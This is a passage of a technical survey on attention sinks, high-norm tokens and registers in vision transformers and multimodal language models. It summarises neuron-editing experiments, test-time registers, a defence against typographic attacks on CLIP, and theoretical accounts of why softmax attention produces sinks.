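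The procedure used 30,000 unlabelled ImageNet photographs and took about six hours on one V100 graphics processor. It raised DINOv2's segmentation score on ADE20k from 48.83 to 51.11, while the version trained from scratch with registers scored 49.03. The fine-tuning also rewards smooth feature maps, which themselves help segmentation, so the higher score does not prove that removing high norms helps more than moving them. Linear classification accuracy fell from 86.53% to 86.29%, compared with 87.10% for the model with registers. Removing most of DINOv2's high-norm patches evidently does little harm, even without registers to replace them.

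Wang and colleagues also conclude that the high-norm tokens contain essentially no information about the image, since they are almost identical everywhere. This conflicts with the probing results of Darcet and colleagues, but long vectors can differ substantially even when the angle between them is small. Two vectors with a norm of 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart differ by about 42, which is not far below the norm of an ordinary token. A probe could extract information about the image from that difference.

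*Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for adding registers to an already trained encoder. The method uses two copies of the encoder, a teacher that stays frozen and a student that receives 16 new registers. The student is trained to reproduce a cleaned version of the teacher's features.

Chen and colleagues clean the teacher's features by running it on ten versions of each image, some shifted and some mirrored, then moving the features back into place and averaging them. This works because artifacts do not move with the picture. If a photograph of a dog shifts two patches to the right, the dog's features shift with it, but the artifacts do not shift by the same amount. Averaging therefore preserves the dog's features, which line up again, and weakens the artifacts, which land in different places. The method needs no labels,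 and training adjusts only the registers, the patch and position embeddings and the last attention layer.

For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, the average score for segmenting images from text descriptions rose from 32.21 to 41.85 across eight benchmarks. This gain can't be attributed to the registers alone, because other weights changed too. In a separate comparison, even one register brought the student's features much closer to the cleaned ones, and the benefit levelled off after about four.

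Chen and colleagues also report that artifacts in CLIP and OpenCLIP generally have lower norms than the surrounding patches, contrary to what Darcet and colleagues found in OpenCLIP. The choice of features may again explain the conflict. In OpenCLIP Base, Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the same tokens had unusually low norms in the last layer's queries, keys and values but unusually high norms in the output. The CLIP model that Chen and colleagues repaired takes its patch features from the last layer's values.

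### Encoders that ship with registers

Meta has released DINOv2 both with and without registers, so readers cannot tell from the name alone which version a study used. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), for example, uses both versions of DINOv2 Small. It labels tokens with the top 2.37% of norms in layer 8 as high-norm, a share that Darcet and colleagues measured at the output of the giant model. Since Small has no separate high-norm group at its output, a comparison between these tokens and the registers may not apply to the larger models.

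*DINOv3* tested several remedies for high-norm patches while developing its 7-billion-parameter model. Four registers removed these patches, whereas a learned bias in the attention computation left some of them. The DINOv3 vision transformers therefore include registers. The ConvNeXt models in the same family are convolutional networks, so they have no token sequence to add registers to.

Attention bias is still used as an alternative to registers because it adds no tokens. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, trained DINOv2 Large with attention bias. They argued that neither registers nor attention bias is sufficient, because [CLS] and the patches still share the same weights despite their different roles. Giving them separate normalisation layers raised the average segmentation score from 64.5 to 65.6, while ImageNet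 accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.1%.

Registers are less common in encoders trained on captions, such as the one in LLaVA-1.5. Researchers can add registers to such an encoder by retraining it, by distillation, as Chen and colleagues did, or by editing its neurons to create test-time registers, as Jiang and colleagues did.

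## Editing neurons to move high-norm tokens out of the image

Jiang and colleagues found that a small set of neurons in a trained encoder largely controls where high-norm tokens appear. By editing the activations of these neurons while the model runs, they moved the high norms from one patch to another, or out of the image and into an extra token. The method needs no training because the weights do not change, whereas Chen and colleagues had to fine-tune part of the encoder. Editing neurons also tests cause more directly than comparing two separately trained encoders, which can differ by chance as well as in their registers.

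### Finding the neurons

Most of the analysis concerns OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers. Jiang and colleagues ran it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded the largest patch norm after every attention step and every MLP. The norm jumps after the MLP of layer 6, and the [CLS] token then attends strongly to a few patches. This order suggests that the MLP creates the high-norm tokens and that the strong attention results from them.

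An MLP consists of neurons. For each token, a neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds its own fixed output vector to the token's hidden state, multiplied by that number. If $a_n(x_t)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at token $t$, $w_n$ is the neuron's output vector and $b$ is a constant, then:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x_t) = \sum_n a_n(x_t)\, w_n + b$$

A layer of this encoder has about 3,000 neurons, but fewer than ten in layer 6 were consistently very active at high-norm positions. Plotted over the image, the activations of such a neuron form nearly the same pattern as the patch norms at the encoder's output. Some neurons in earlier layers have the same pattern before any norm has become unusual. Jiang and colleagues call all of these register neurons, and they find them with a short search:

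1. Run the encoder on a small set of images and measure the patch norms at the layer where high norms first appear.
2. Mark every patch whose norm exceeds a cutoff.
3. For each neuron up to and including that layer, average the activation over all the marked patches.
4. Keep the neurons with the highest averages.

For OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, they set the cutoff at 75 and kept the top ten neurons out of about 37,000. For DINOv2 Large, they set it at 150, searched up to layer 17 of 24 (counting from 0) and kept 45 neurons. The researcher has to choose these settings for each model, and a poor cutoff would make the search average over ordinary patches.

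The search only shows a correlation. A neuron that is active wherever norms are high might cause the high norms, or it might respond to the same feature of the patch that the real cause responds to.

### Moving high norms to a chosen patch

To test for cause, Jiang and colleagues changed the activations and let the rest of the encoder run as usual. For each register neuron, they copied its highest activation in the image to a chosen position $p$ and set its activation to zero everywhere else:

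$$a_n(x_p) \leftarrow \max_t a_n(x_t), \qquad a_n(x_t) \leftarrow 0 \;\text{ for } t \neq p$$

Suppose a register neuron has its highest activation, 30, at a patch of blank sky above a boat. The edit sets the neuron's activation to 30 at a patch on the boat's hull and to 0 at every other patch, including the sky.

The chosen patch then took on the high norm and the strong attention from [CLS], and the other patches lost them. This worked for randomly picked patches in both OpenCLIP and DINOv2, and in DINOv2 Jiang and colleagues arranged the high-norm tokens into shapes. A patch therefore does not have to show plain background to become a high-norm token. Darcet and colleagues' finding that these tokens sit on redundant patches describes where the register neurons are normally active, but the later layers respond the same way when the activation is elsewhere.

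Two controls in OpenCLIP support Jiang and colleagues' choice of register neurons. In the first, they picked the same number of neurons at random in each layer and moved their highest activations to a chosen patch, whose norm stayed low. In the second, they gave the random neurons the much larger activations of the register neurons, and the norm still stayed low. A large activation is not enough, so the neuron's output vector must matter too. The four register neurons they examined in layer 5 all had large output weights in the same few dimensions, such as 408 and 579, and random neurons did not. If these weights also have matching signs, the neurons' contributions add up in those dimensions, which would explain the massive activations that Sun and colleagues found in CLIP's patch tokens.

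### Test-time registers

Jiang and colleagues also moved the register neurons' activations to a token that belongs to no patch, a vector of zeros added to the input sequence. This test-time register took on the high norm and drew the [CLS] attention, just as a chosen patch had. Initializing it with random values or the average patch instead of zeros made almost no difference, probably because the large activations outweigh whatever else the token contains.

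One register was enough. To check this, Jiang and colleagues measured what the registers add to the other tokens in DINOv2 Large's last attention layer:

$$\sum_{j \in \mathcal{R}} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of registers. When they spread the register neurons' activations over five registers instead of one, the result had a cosine similarity of 0.985 with the original. They then took a DINOv2 model trained with four registers and merged the four into one token by keeping the largest entry in each dimension, which gave a similarity of 0.834. Most of the effect of trained registers therefore seems to come from a few large entries, although the registers may also do something that a single merged token cannot reproduce.

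They trained linear layers on the frozen features, as Darcet and colleagues had. Adding a test-time register to DINOv2 Large raised its ADE20k segmentation score from 48.2 to 49.1, the same score as the version with trained registers, and reduced its depth error by about 2%. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. OpenCLIP's segmentation score rose from 40.2 to 40.3.

Object discovery with LOST improved far more. LOST starts from the patch that is similar to the fewest others, on the assumption that objects cover less of a photograph than the background does. A high-norm token on blank sky resembles few other patches, so LOST can wrongly select it as the object. The table gives LOST's scores in percent.

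| Encoder | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 32.2 | 36.8 | 25.4 |
| DINOv2 with trained registers | 56.2 | 60.2 | 42.3 |
| DINOv2 with a test-time register | 53.8 | 57.9 | 41.9 |
| OpenCLIP | 30.8 | 35.9 | 23.4 |
| OpenCLIP with a test-time register | 30.9 | 35.9 | 23.6 |

On VOC 2007, the test-time register gave DINOv2 90% of the improvement that trained registers gave. DINOv2 has the same weights with and without the test-time register, so differences in training cannot explain the 21.6-point gain. The high norms on patches must have caused most of LOST's difficulty with DINOv2. Jiang and colleagues report each model's best score over the keys, queries and values of its last four layers, which probably makes all the scores somewhat optimistic but does not obviously favour one version.

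OpenCLIP barely changed, most likely because its values contain few artifacts. Its scores didn't fall, although they had when Darcet and colleagues trained it with registers. That earlier decline may therefore have come from differences between the two training runs.

### Zeroing the neurons

Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler edit, setting the register neurons to zero at every position. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, this reduced zero-shot ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. In zero-shot classification, the model matches an image to written class names without any extra training. Moving the same activations to a test-time register caused no such loss, so the large activation evidently has to be present somewhere, though not necessarily on the patch where it normally appears.

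A further experiment narrows down what the computation needs. Jiang and colleagues zeroed the register neurons again but gave every attention head one extra key $k'$ and one extra value $v'$:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top \;\; k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^\top \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, $d$ is the dimension of a key, and $k'$ and $v'$ are the average key and value of a test-time register over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, even though no token in any layer had a high norm. The later layers therefore need the key and value that a high-norm token would normally supply to attention, rather than the high norm itself. Since $k'$ and $v'$ were the same for every image, zero-shot classification in this model also doesn't seem to depend on anything the high-norm token stores about the particular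 image.

The drop from zeroing alone appears to conflict with the 2026 blog post's finding that CLIP kept its accuracy without a few of its patch sinks. A possible explanation is that other patches could still have become sinks in the blog post's test, whereas zeroing the register neurons prevents this. The experiments used different checkpoints, so this explanation is untested.

It would be a mistake to read the 15.7-point loss as the amount of information that high-norm tokens contribute. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, demonstrated the problem in models trained with registers. They replaced the registers' hidden states after every layer with zeros, with their average over many images, with random noise of the same mean and variance, or with the registers of other images. They then tested classification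 accuracy and segmentation with linear probes. These are the scores for the Small models, in percent:

| Registers replaced with | DINOv2, classification | DINOv2, segmentation | DINOv3, classification | DINOv3, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unchanged) | 67.3 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Average over images | 67.0 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Matched noise | 67.0 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 78.6 |
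| Registers of other images | 67.8 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 |

Only replacing the registers with zeros did substantial damage. If these tasks depended on what the registers store about each image, swapping registers between images should have hurt as well. The swap did have some effect, since it slightly changed the patch features. By contrast, replacing the [CLS] token with its average reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Parodi and colleagues conclude that the models depend on the presence of plausible register states, and that zeros are so unlike these states that they disrupt every later layer. The results were similar in the Base models.

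OpenCLIP recovers when given a constant key and value, which fits this account. Zeroing the register neurons removes something that later layers were trained with, and most of the loss in accuracy comes from that disruption. Neither experiment rules out that the image-specific content of these tokens matters in other tasks. Parodi and colleagues tested only frozen encoders and note that the content might become important under fine-tuning.

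### Covering written words with high-norm tokens

Darcet and colleagues argued that a patch token loses the content of its own patch when it becomes a high-norm token. Jiang and colleagues could test this directly because they could choose which patches became high-norm tokens, and they chose patches containing misleading text.

CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a word written on an object causes the model to misclassify it. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) introduced a dataset of 1,000 photographs of objects from 100 categories, each with a tag naming a different category. One shows a frisbee tagged "pen". Jiang and colleagues used text-recognition software to find the largest area of text in each photograph, moved the high-norm tokens onto the patches covering it, and compared CLIP's summary of the image with the true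 label and the label on the tag.

| Treatment | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5 |
| Text painted over with the area's average colour | 7.6 |
| High-norm tokens moved onto the text | 7.5 |

Moving the high-norm tokens stopped the attack as well as removing the text from the photograph did, although the input still contained every pixel of the text. If the encoder had copied the word to other tokens before the patches took on high norms, the attack would still have succeeded. Jiang and colleagues infer that the information is lost, not transferred. Layer normalisation is a likely cause, because when it rescales a vector with a few huge entries, the other entries end up close to zero before later layers read them.

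*Dyslexify* (2025) trained linear probes on every layer of several CLIP models and found that information about the written word appeared abruptly in the [CLS] token, in the second half of the layers. Jiang and colleagues edited neurons early in the network, so the text patches were probably unreadable by the time this information would have reached [CLS]. *Dyslexify* also defends against typographic attacks, but it acts on the later step by switching off the attention heads that add typographic information to [CLS].

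As a practical defence, the neuron edit has little advantage over painting over the text, since both require knowing where the text is. It is more useful as evidence about ordinary photographs, where high-norm tokens presumably erase the content of their own patches in the same way. This would matter if a user asked about a small detail that appeared only in such a patch.

### A test-time register inside LLaVA

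Jiang and colleagues also added a test-time register to the vision encoder of the vision-language model LLaVA-Llama-3-8B. The encoder is a CLIP ViT-L/14, like that of LLaVA-1.5. They used 100 register neurons out of about 100,000. The register passed through the encoder's layers, but they discarded it before the projector, so the decoder received the usual number of visual tokens, without the high norms.

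The average score over eight benchmarks was 46.2 both before and after the edit. Changes in individual scores ranged from a rise of 0.8 points on HallusionBench, which tests for false statements about images, to falls of 0.5 on a set of science diagrams and on a general question set. The decoder had not been retrained on the edited tokens, so it evidently worked without the high norms and whatever the high-norm tokens had stored. The edit also removed the matching artifacts from the decoder's attention maps.

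An unchanged average score is limited evidence because the edit could have two small effects that cancel out. It removes any summary of the whole image that the high-norm tokens held, which could lower scores, and restores the local content of their patches, which could raise them. Most benchmark questions also don't depend on a particular patch of background, so the restored detail would hardly affect these scores.

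### What decides where the neurons are active

The edits show that register neurons determine where high-norm tokens appear, but they don't explain why the neurons are active at one patch of sky and inactive at the next. In OpenCLIP, editing register neurons in layer 5 or before automatically changes the activations in layer 6. Activity in earlier layers therefore explains part of the pattern, but not what activates the earliest register neurons. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only neurons and that attention layers or position embeddings may also contribute. Position embeddings are plausible contributors in at least some models, since swapping them moved the corner sinks in the blog post's DINOv2 experiment.

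Jiang and colleagues also report that test-time registers performed slightly differently from the tokens they replace, which suggests that the two are not fully equivalent. Most of their results come from OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 Large, where a few neurons in the middle of the network produce a sudden jump in norm that the search can detect. The blog post found very strong sinks in SigLIP but only modest growth in norm, so a search that begins with a norm cutoff might miss the responsible neurons, if there are any.

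## Theory: why softmax attention produces sinks

Register neurons explain how high-norm tokens form in OpenCLIP and DINOv2, but not why training produces these neurons. Most explanations start from the fact that a query's attention weights must sum to one, so a head cannot return zero when no token suits the query. A sink lets the head add almost nothing in that case. Most of the theory concerns text models, and only some of it applies to vision encoders.

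### A place for unused attention

Suppose a head should act only when the previous token is an apostrophe. It can attend to two tokens: the beginning-of-sequence token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and the previous token, whose value vector has length 10. The beginning-of-sequence token always has a score of 1. The previous token has a score of 7 if it is an apostrophe and −5 otherwise.

After an apostrophe, the previous token's score is 6 higher than the beginning-of-sequence token's, so it receives 99.75% of the attention and adds a vector of length 9.98. After any other token, its score is 6 lower, so it receives 0.25% and adds a vector of length 0.02, while the beginning-of-sequence token adds one of length 0.10. The head's output is then close to zero, although its attention weights still sum to one. Without the beginning-of-sequence token, the previous token would receive all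 of the attention and add a vector of length 10, whatever its score.

A sink of this kind needs a key that gives it a steady, fairly high score and a value vector close to zero. In longer sequences, its score must also exceed the other tokens' scores by a larger margin. If there were 576 irrelevant tokens, each with a score of −5, a margin of 6 would no longer be enough. The sink's share of attention would fall to 41%, and the margin would have to rise to about 12.4 to restore the original share.

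*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a real head of this type in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a language model. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-sequence token. In the paper's plot of value norms, the apostrophe has the largest norm and the beginning-of-sequence token has the smallest.

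A sink token's key can have a small norm. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's hidden state has a very large norm, but its keys and values have unusually small norms. The token still gets high attention scores because its keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries.

### A task that forces a sink

These observations show that trained models use sinks to keep heads inactive, but a different solution might work equally well. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that for one type of task there is no alternative. The input is a sequence of at least four vectors. The first is a beginning-of-sequence token that is always the same, and one of the others, at a random position $j$, is marked as the trigger. Every token except the first also has at least two content coordinates, drawn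 independently from a continuous distribution with bounded density. The model must output the average of the tokens so far at the trigger, leaving out the first token, and zero everywhere else:

$$y^{(j)} = \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j} x^{(k)}, \qquad y^{(i)} = 0 \;\text{ for } i \neq j$$

The first theorem covers a single softmax attention layer with a causal mask. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every model with a worst-case error of at most $\eta$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

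$$\alpha_{i,1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } i \neq j$$

In other words, an accurate enough model must put nearly all of its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an accurate model left a fixed share of attention on ordinary tokens at positions where the output should be zero. The value matrix would then have to map those tokens to nearly zero. Because the content is random, this would affect many tokens, including some pairs $z$ and $z'$ that clearly differ in one coordinate. If $z$ comes just before the trigger in one sequence and $z'$ does in another, the correct averages differ by $(z - z')/2$. But the value matrix maps both tokens to nearly zero, so the model's two outputs can differ significantly only along one direction, set by the trigger token. With two or more content coordinates, some such pair differs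 in another direction, so the model must get at least one average wrong.

For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves a weaker result. When the trigger is at position 3 or later, at least one layer must have a sink at some position other than the trigger, but the theorem does not establish which one. In the experiments, a model with four layers and four heads per layer had strong sinks in some heads, while one head in the last layer gave the first token almost no attention.

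The result depends more on the attention weights having a required total than on the exponential in softmax. ReLU attention has no required total. It sets negative scores to zero and, in this version, divides the rest by the number of preceding positions, so all of a query's weights can be zero. Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU layer that solves the task exactly with no attention to the first token, and small trained ReLU models also solved it without sinks. The proof of the first theorem extends to any attention mechanism whose weights must sum to at least some positive constant, provided that adding a token never increases the weight of an existing one.

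The theorems apply to a simplified transformer with one head per layer, no MLPs and no residual stream. In a full transformer, a second head or an MLP could in principle cancel an unwanted output. The task also makes the first token a convenient sink. That token can attend only to itself and must output zero, so any accurate model has to give it a value close to zero.

### Sinks as fixed biases

Sun and colleagues propose a slightly different function. On their account, a sink can add a substantial vector, as long as it is always nearly the same one. They divided the attention output for token $k$ into a part from the sinks, $\mathcal{C}$, and a part from all other tokens:

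$$\text{output}_k = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}} \alpha_{ki} v_i + \sum_{i \notin \mathcal{C}} \alpha_{ki} v_i$$

In LLaMA2-7B, the first part was almost identical across tokens in a sentence and very similar across sentences. It therefore works like a bias, a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input. Later layers can learn to compensate for a constant, so a head that always adds the same vector gives them no more information than one that adds nothing. On this view, the no-operation head is the special case where the constant is close to zero.

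To test the idea, Sun and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-2: a standard one, one with an extra sink token at the start of the text, and one with a learned extra key and value in every head. All three performed equally well, but only the third had no massive activations. The standard model apparently developed them because it had no other way to create a bias.

Sun and colleagues found similar results in vision transformers. In CLIP ViT-L, massive activations first appeared at layer 13. Setting the two largest to zero reduced ImageNet accuracy substantially, whereas setting them to their averages hardly changed it. In the giant DINOv2 model with registers, massive activations appeared only in the third register, which also received most of the [CLS] token's attention in the last layer. They then replaced every register's hidden state with its average over 10,000 images after every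 layer.

| DINOv2 size | Accuracy with normal registers (%) | Accuracy with averaged registers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.9 | 81.7 |
| Base | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| Large | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| Giant | 87.0 | 87.0 |

They conclude that registers are learned biases. Later tests by Parodi and colleagues are consistent with these scores, though registers may still hold image information that ImageNet classification does not need.

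### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that keeping heads inactive also solves a problem that grows with the size of the model. Every attention step averages value vectors, and repeated averaging makes tokens more alike. In a deep model with a long input, tokens could lose the differences that later layers need. Barbero and colleagues measure this mixing by how much a small change in token $i$ at the input affects token $j$ after $L$ layers, and derive an upper bound:

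$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar{\alpha}^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar{\alpha}^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

The sum covers every route from $i$ to $j$ through tokens in the layers between. Each $\bar{\alpha}$ adds up the attention weights over all heads, plus a term for the residual stream, and $C$ is a constant. If 80% of every token's attention goes to a sink, and the remaining weights shrink to a fifth of their former size, the contribution of a route through three attention steps falls to 0.8% of its former value. The first token of a text is a particularly good sink for this purpose, because the causal mask prevents it from passing on information from later tokens. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing the input would also change them.

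Barbero and colleagues tested the prediction that larger models and longer training texts produce more sinks. In the LLaMA 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8B model gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on different text lengths. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths, even though all the models reached similar losses.

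Their direct intervention, removing the beginning-of-sequence token, is harder to interpret. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the network without the token. But removing the token can also disrupt a model that has always relied on it. In one of their small models, it reduced the share of sink heads from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed token at the start still formed sinks at the first position, in 65% of heads, so the position seems to matter more than the token itself.

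### Sinks as tags

The bias and no-operation accounts fit a single sink at the start of the text but are less convincing for additional sinks whose positions depend on the input. For example, a vision-language decoder already has a text sink, so the need for an idle position does not explain why some visual tokens also become sinks.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that later sinks mark groups of tokens through a mechanism they call "catch, tag, release". Tokens after the sink attend to it, the sink's value adds the same vector to all of them, and deeper layers use this tag to recognise the group. They found two sinks in one head in layer 3 of the language model Phi-3 Medium. The head's outputs clustered by which sink a token had attended to, and similar clusters appeared in layer 17.

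Zhang and colleagues also constructed a two-layer model that averages only the numbers after a separator. For the sequence 5, 3, [SEP], 2, 4, 6, the answer is 4. In the first layer, the last three numbers attend to [SEP] and receive a large tag. In the second layer, the final token gives equal attention to the three tagged numbers and almost none to the rest. Their theorem shows that particular weights work. It does not rule out other solutions, so it does not prove their claim that averaging requires this mechanism.

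Their evidence from real models is also indirect. They used several methods to remove half of Phi-3 Medium's parameters. The compressed models that lost some of their sinks benefited less from worked examples in the prompt, but compression had changed much else in them too. Unlike the no-operation account, the tagging account requires a sink value large enough to leave a detectable mark. Measuring the sink's contribution, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for [SEP] in BERT, could help distinguish the two accounts, although a large contribution alone would not show whether the sink acts as a tag or a bias.

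### Models that do not need sinks

If sinks exist to keep heads inactive, a model with another way to switch off its heads should form fewer of them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by multiplying the attention output $Y$ by a learned gate:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW)$$

Here $X$ is the normalised hidden state of the token whose query is being processed, $W$ is a learned matrix, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\sigma$ maps each gate value to a number between 0 and 1. A gate near zero brings the output close to zero whatever the attention weights are. Qiu and colleagues compared several gates in language models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token.

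| Gate | Attention to first token (%) | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for every output entry | 4.8 | 94 | 5.761 |
| One gate per head | 7.3 | 98 | 5.792 |
| Gates shared between heads | 30.1 | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gate on the values | 29.7 | 125 | 5.820 |
| Gate independent of the input | 36.4 | 471 | 5.917 |
| Gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1 | 892 | 5.900 |

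The gate in the last row can reduce a head's output by at most half, so it cannot switch the head off, and the sink barely changed. The separate gates for each output entry averaged 0.116, so they suppressed most of the output. The no-operation account predicts this pattern.

The gate on the values reduced the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention, so massive activations are not necessary for a sink. Perplexity improved with every gate, including this one, so the gates must do more than remove the sink. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the extra nonlinearity between the value and output matrices.

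The effect of sinks on long inputs is less clear. Gated and ordinary models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens (79.8 and 79.5) after training at that length. When Qiu and colleagues extended both models to 128,000 tokens by changing the position encoding, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. They suggest that the sink pattern adapts poorly to the new encoding but offer no rigorous explanation.

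### What carries over to vision encoders

A vision encoder's attention weights also sum to one, so its heads need an idle position too. But without a causal mask, every query can see every token, so visibility doesn't single out one token as the sink. Lu and colleagues found that dormant patches can replace blocked sinks, which suggests that several patches could serve equally well as sinks.

Ran-Milo's theorem does not apply directly, because the proof relies on the causal mask and the task includes a token with fixed content. Some encoders include a [CLS] token with every image, but its content varies because it has to collect a summary of the image. The no-operation account does have some experimental support in vision. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work in which gating reduced both extreme attention and outlier activations in a vision transformer.

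The bias account has the most direct evidence in encoders. Besides Sun and colleagues' results, Jiang and colleagues found that a constant key and value could replace the large activation that OpenCLIP would otherwise require somewhere. However, the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 model still had some high-norm patches when trained from scratch with a learned attention bias, so a bias does not always remove them.

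The over-mixing explanation is harder to apply to vision transformers. A sink patch can attend to every other patch, so it could pass a change in one part of the image on to the rest. However, if a few massive activations dominate its vector, layer normalisation would make its key and value nearly constant, which would limit this effect. Among DINOv2 models, only the larger ones have high-norm tokens, which fits the predicted effect of size, but small models of other families also have them, which does not fit. The evidence for tagging comes entirely from text models, and probing experiments can test whether visual sinks carry useful information.

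Softmax also does not explain which token an already trained encoder will use as a sink. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* added eight registers to a SigLIP encoder whose sinks sat at a few fixed positions. Early in training, the registers had barely changed and the old sinks were still there. The paper then copied the position embeddings of the strongest sinks into the registers and replaced the original embeddings with averages.

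## Measuring activations: two kinds of visual sink in multimodal decoders

LLaVA-1.5 joins CLIP to a language decoder, and both networks had already formed sinks separately. Some of the visual tokens entering the decoder were already high-norm tokens in CLIP, and the decoder creates further sinks.

In LLaVA-1.5, the same irrelevant patches drew attention whatever the word, so Kang and colleagues looked for the cause in the visual tokens themselves. The hidden states of the irrelevant tokens had extreme values in the same few dimensions as the beginning-of-sequence token, while those of visual tokens that matched the word did not.

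### The sink-dimension detector

Kang and colleagues turned this observation into a test. For a hidden state $x$ with $D$ entries, they take the largest absolute value in any sink dimension and divide it by the root mean square of all the entries:

$$\phi(x) = \frac{\max_{d \in \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{sink}}} |x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} x_i^2}}$$

A token counts as a sink at a given layer if this ratio is at least 20 for the hidden state that enters the layer. LLaVA-1.5-7B has a decoder derived from LLaMA-2-7B, and its sink dimensions are 1415 and 2533. Sun and colleagues had found massive activations in the same two dimensions of the text model, so training on images did not change them. The sink dimensions are 2100 and 4743 in LLaVA-1.5-13B, 458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B, and only 3584 in InternVL2-8B.

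The hidden states of LLaVA-1.5-7B have 4,096 entries, so the ratio cannot exceed 64, the square root of 4,096, which it reaches when every entry except one is zero. At a ratio of 20, one entry accounts for 400/4,096, or about 10%, of the vector's squared length. Multiplying every entry by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, so a large norm alone does not make a token pass the test.

The threshold of 20 has some support. When Kang and colleagues plotted the ratio against attention, the heavily attended visual tokens formed two separate groups, one with low ratios and one with high ratios. But some high-ratio tokens receive little attention, so a token can pass the test without receiving as much attention as a sink typically does.

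The detected tokens appear in layer 2 and persist to the last layer. They lie mostly on background, but so do visual tokens in general. In photographs from Pascal VOC, 90.5% of the detected tokens were on background, compared with 82.9% of all visual tokens. In MS COCO the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%.

### Encoder sinks and decoder sinks

*To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that searching the language model's own sink dimensions can miss sinks that come from the vision encoder. It divided visual sinks into encoder sinks, which are already high-norm tokens in the vision encoder, and decoder sinks, which are ordinary tokens there and become sinks inside the language model. *When Sinks Help or Hurt* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the same division and followed both kinds through the layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

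The two studies select encoder sinks differently. Luo and colleagues select CLIP tokens with a norm above 100. Most tokens had norms below 60, and only three to five per image exceeded the cutoff. Choi and colleagues select tokens with a value of at least 60 in dimension 650 of CLIP's second-to-last layer, which supplies the features for the projector. Over 300 images, this value stayed below about 50 for ordinary tokens and was above about 70 for encoder sinks, so the cutoff falls in the gap between them. They found an average of 2.6 encoder sinks per image and about seven decoder sinks at each layer from layer 2 on. Over 98% of the 576 visual tokens were neither kind.

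Both studies use a threshold of 20 to identify decoder sinks, but Luo and colleagues apply it to Kang and colleagues' ratio, while Choi and colleagues apply it to the raw value in dimension 2533. A raw value of 20 corresponds to a ratio of 10 if the root mean square of the hidden state is 2, and to a ratio of 40 if it is 0.5.

Choi and colleagues repeated the analysis on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which combines a SigLIP encoder with a Qwen2 decoder. With a raw threshold of 50, they counted one to five decoder sinks per layer up to layer 18, but 50 to 100 at layers 20 to 22. They attribute the jump to a general growth in hidden states that pushed ordinary tokens over the threshold. Dividing by the root mean square corrects for such growth.

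### What the projector does to an encoder sink

Inside CLIP, an encoder sink has a sharp spike in dimension 650 that is absent in the early layers and prominent by layer 22. At the decoder's input, the spike is gone and the token has a high norm spread over many dimensions.

The structure of the projector explains the change. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix, with no residual connection that would carry the original spike past these steps. Suppose the value $a$ in dimension 650 is much larger than everything else in the vector. The first multiplication then gives approximately

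$$W_1 x \approx a\, w_{650}$$

where $w_{650}$ is column 650 of the matrix $W_1$. That column has thousands of entries of various sizes, so one large number becomes many moderately large ones.

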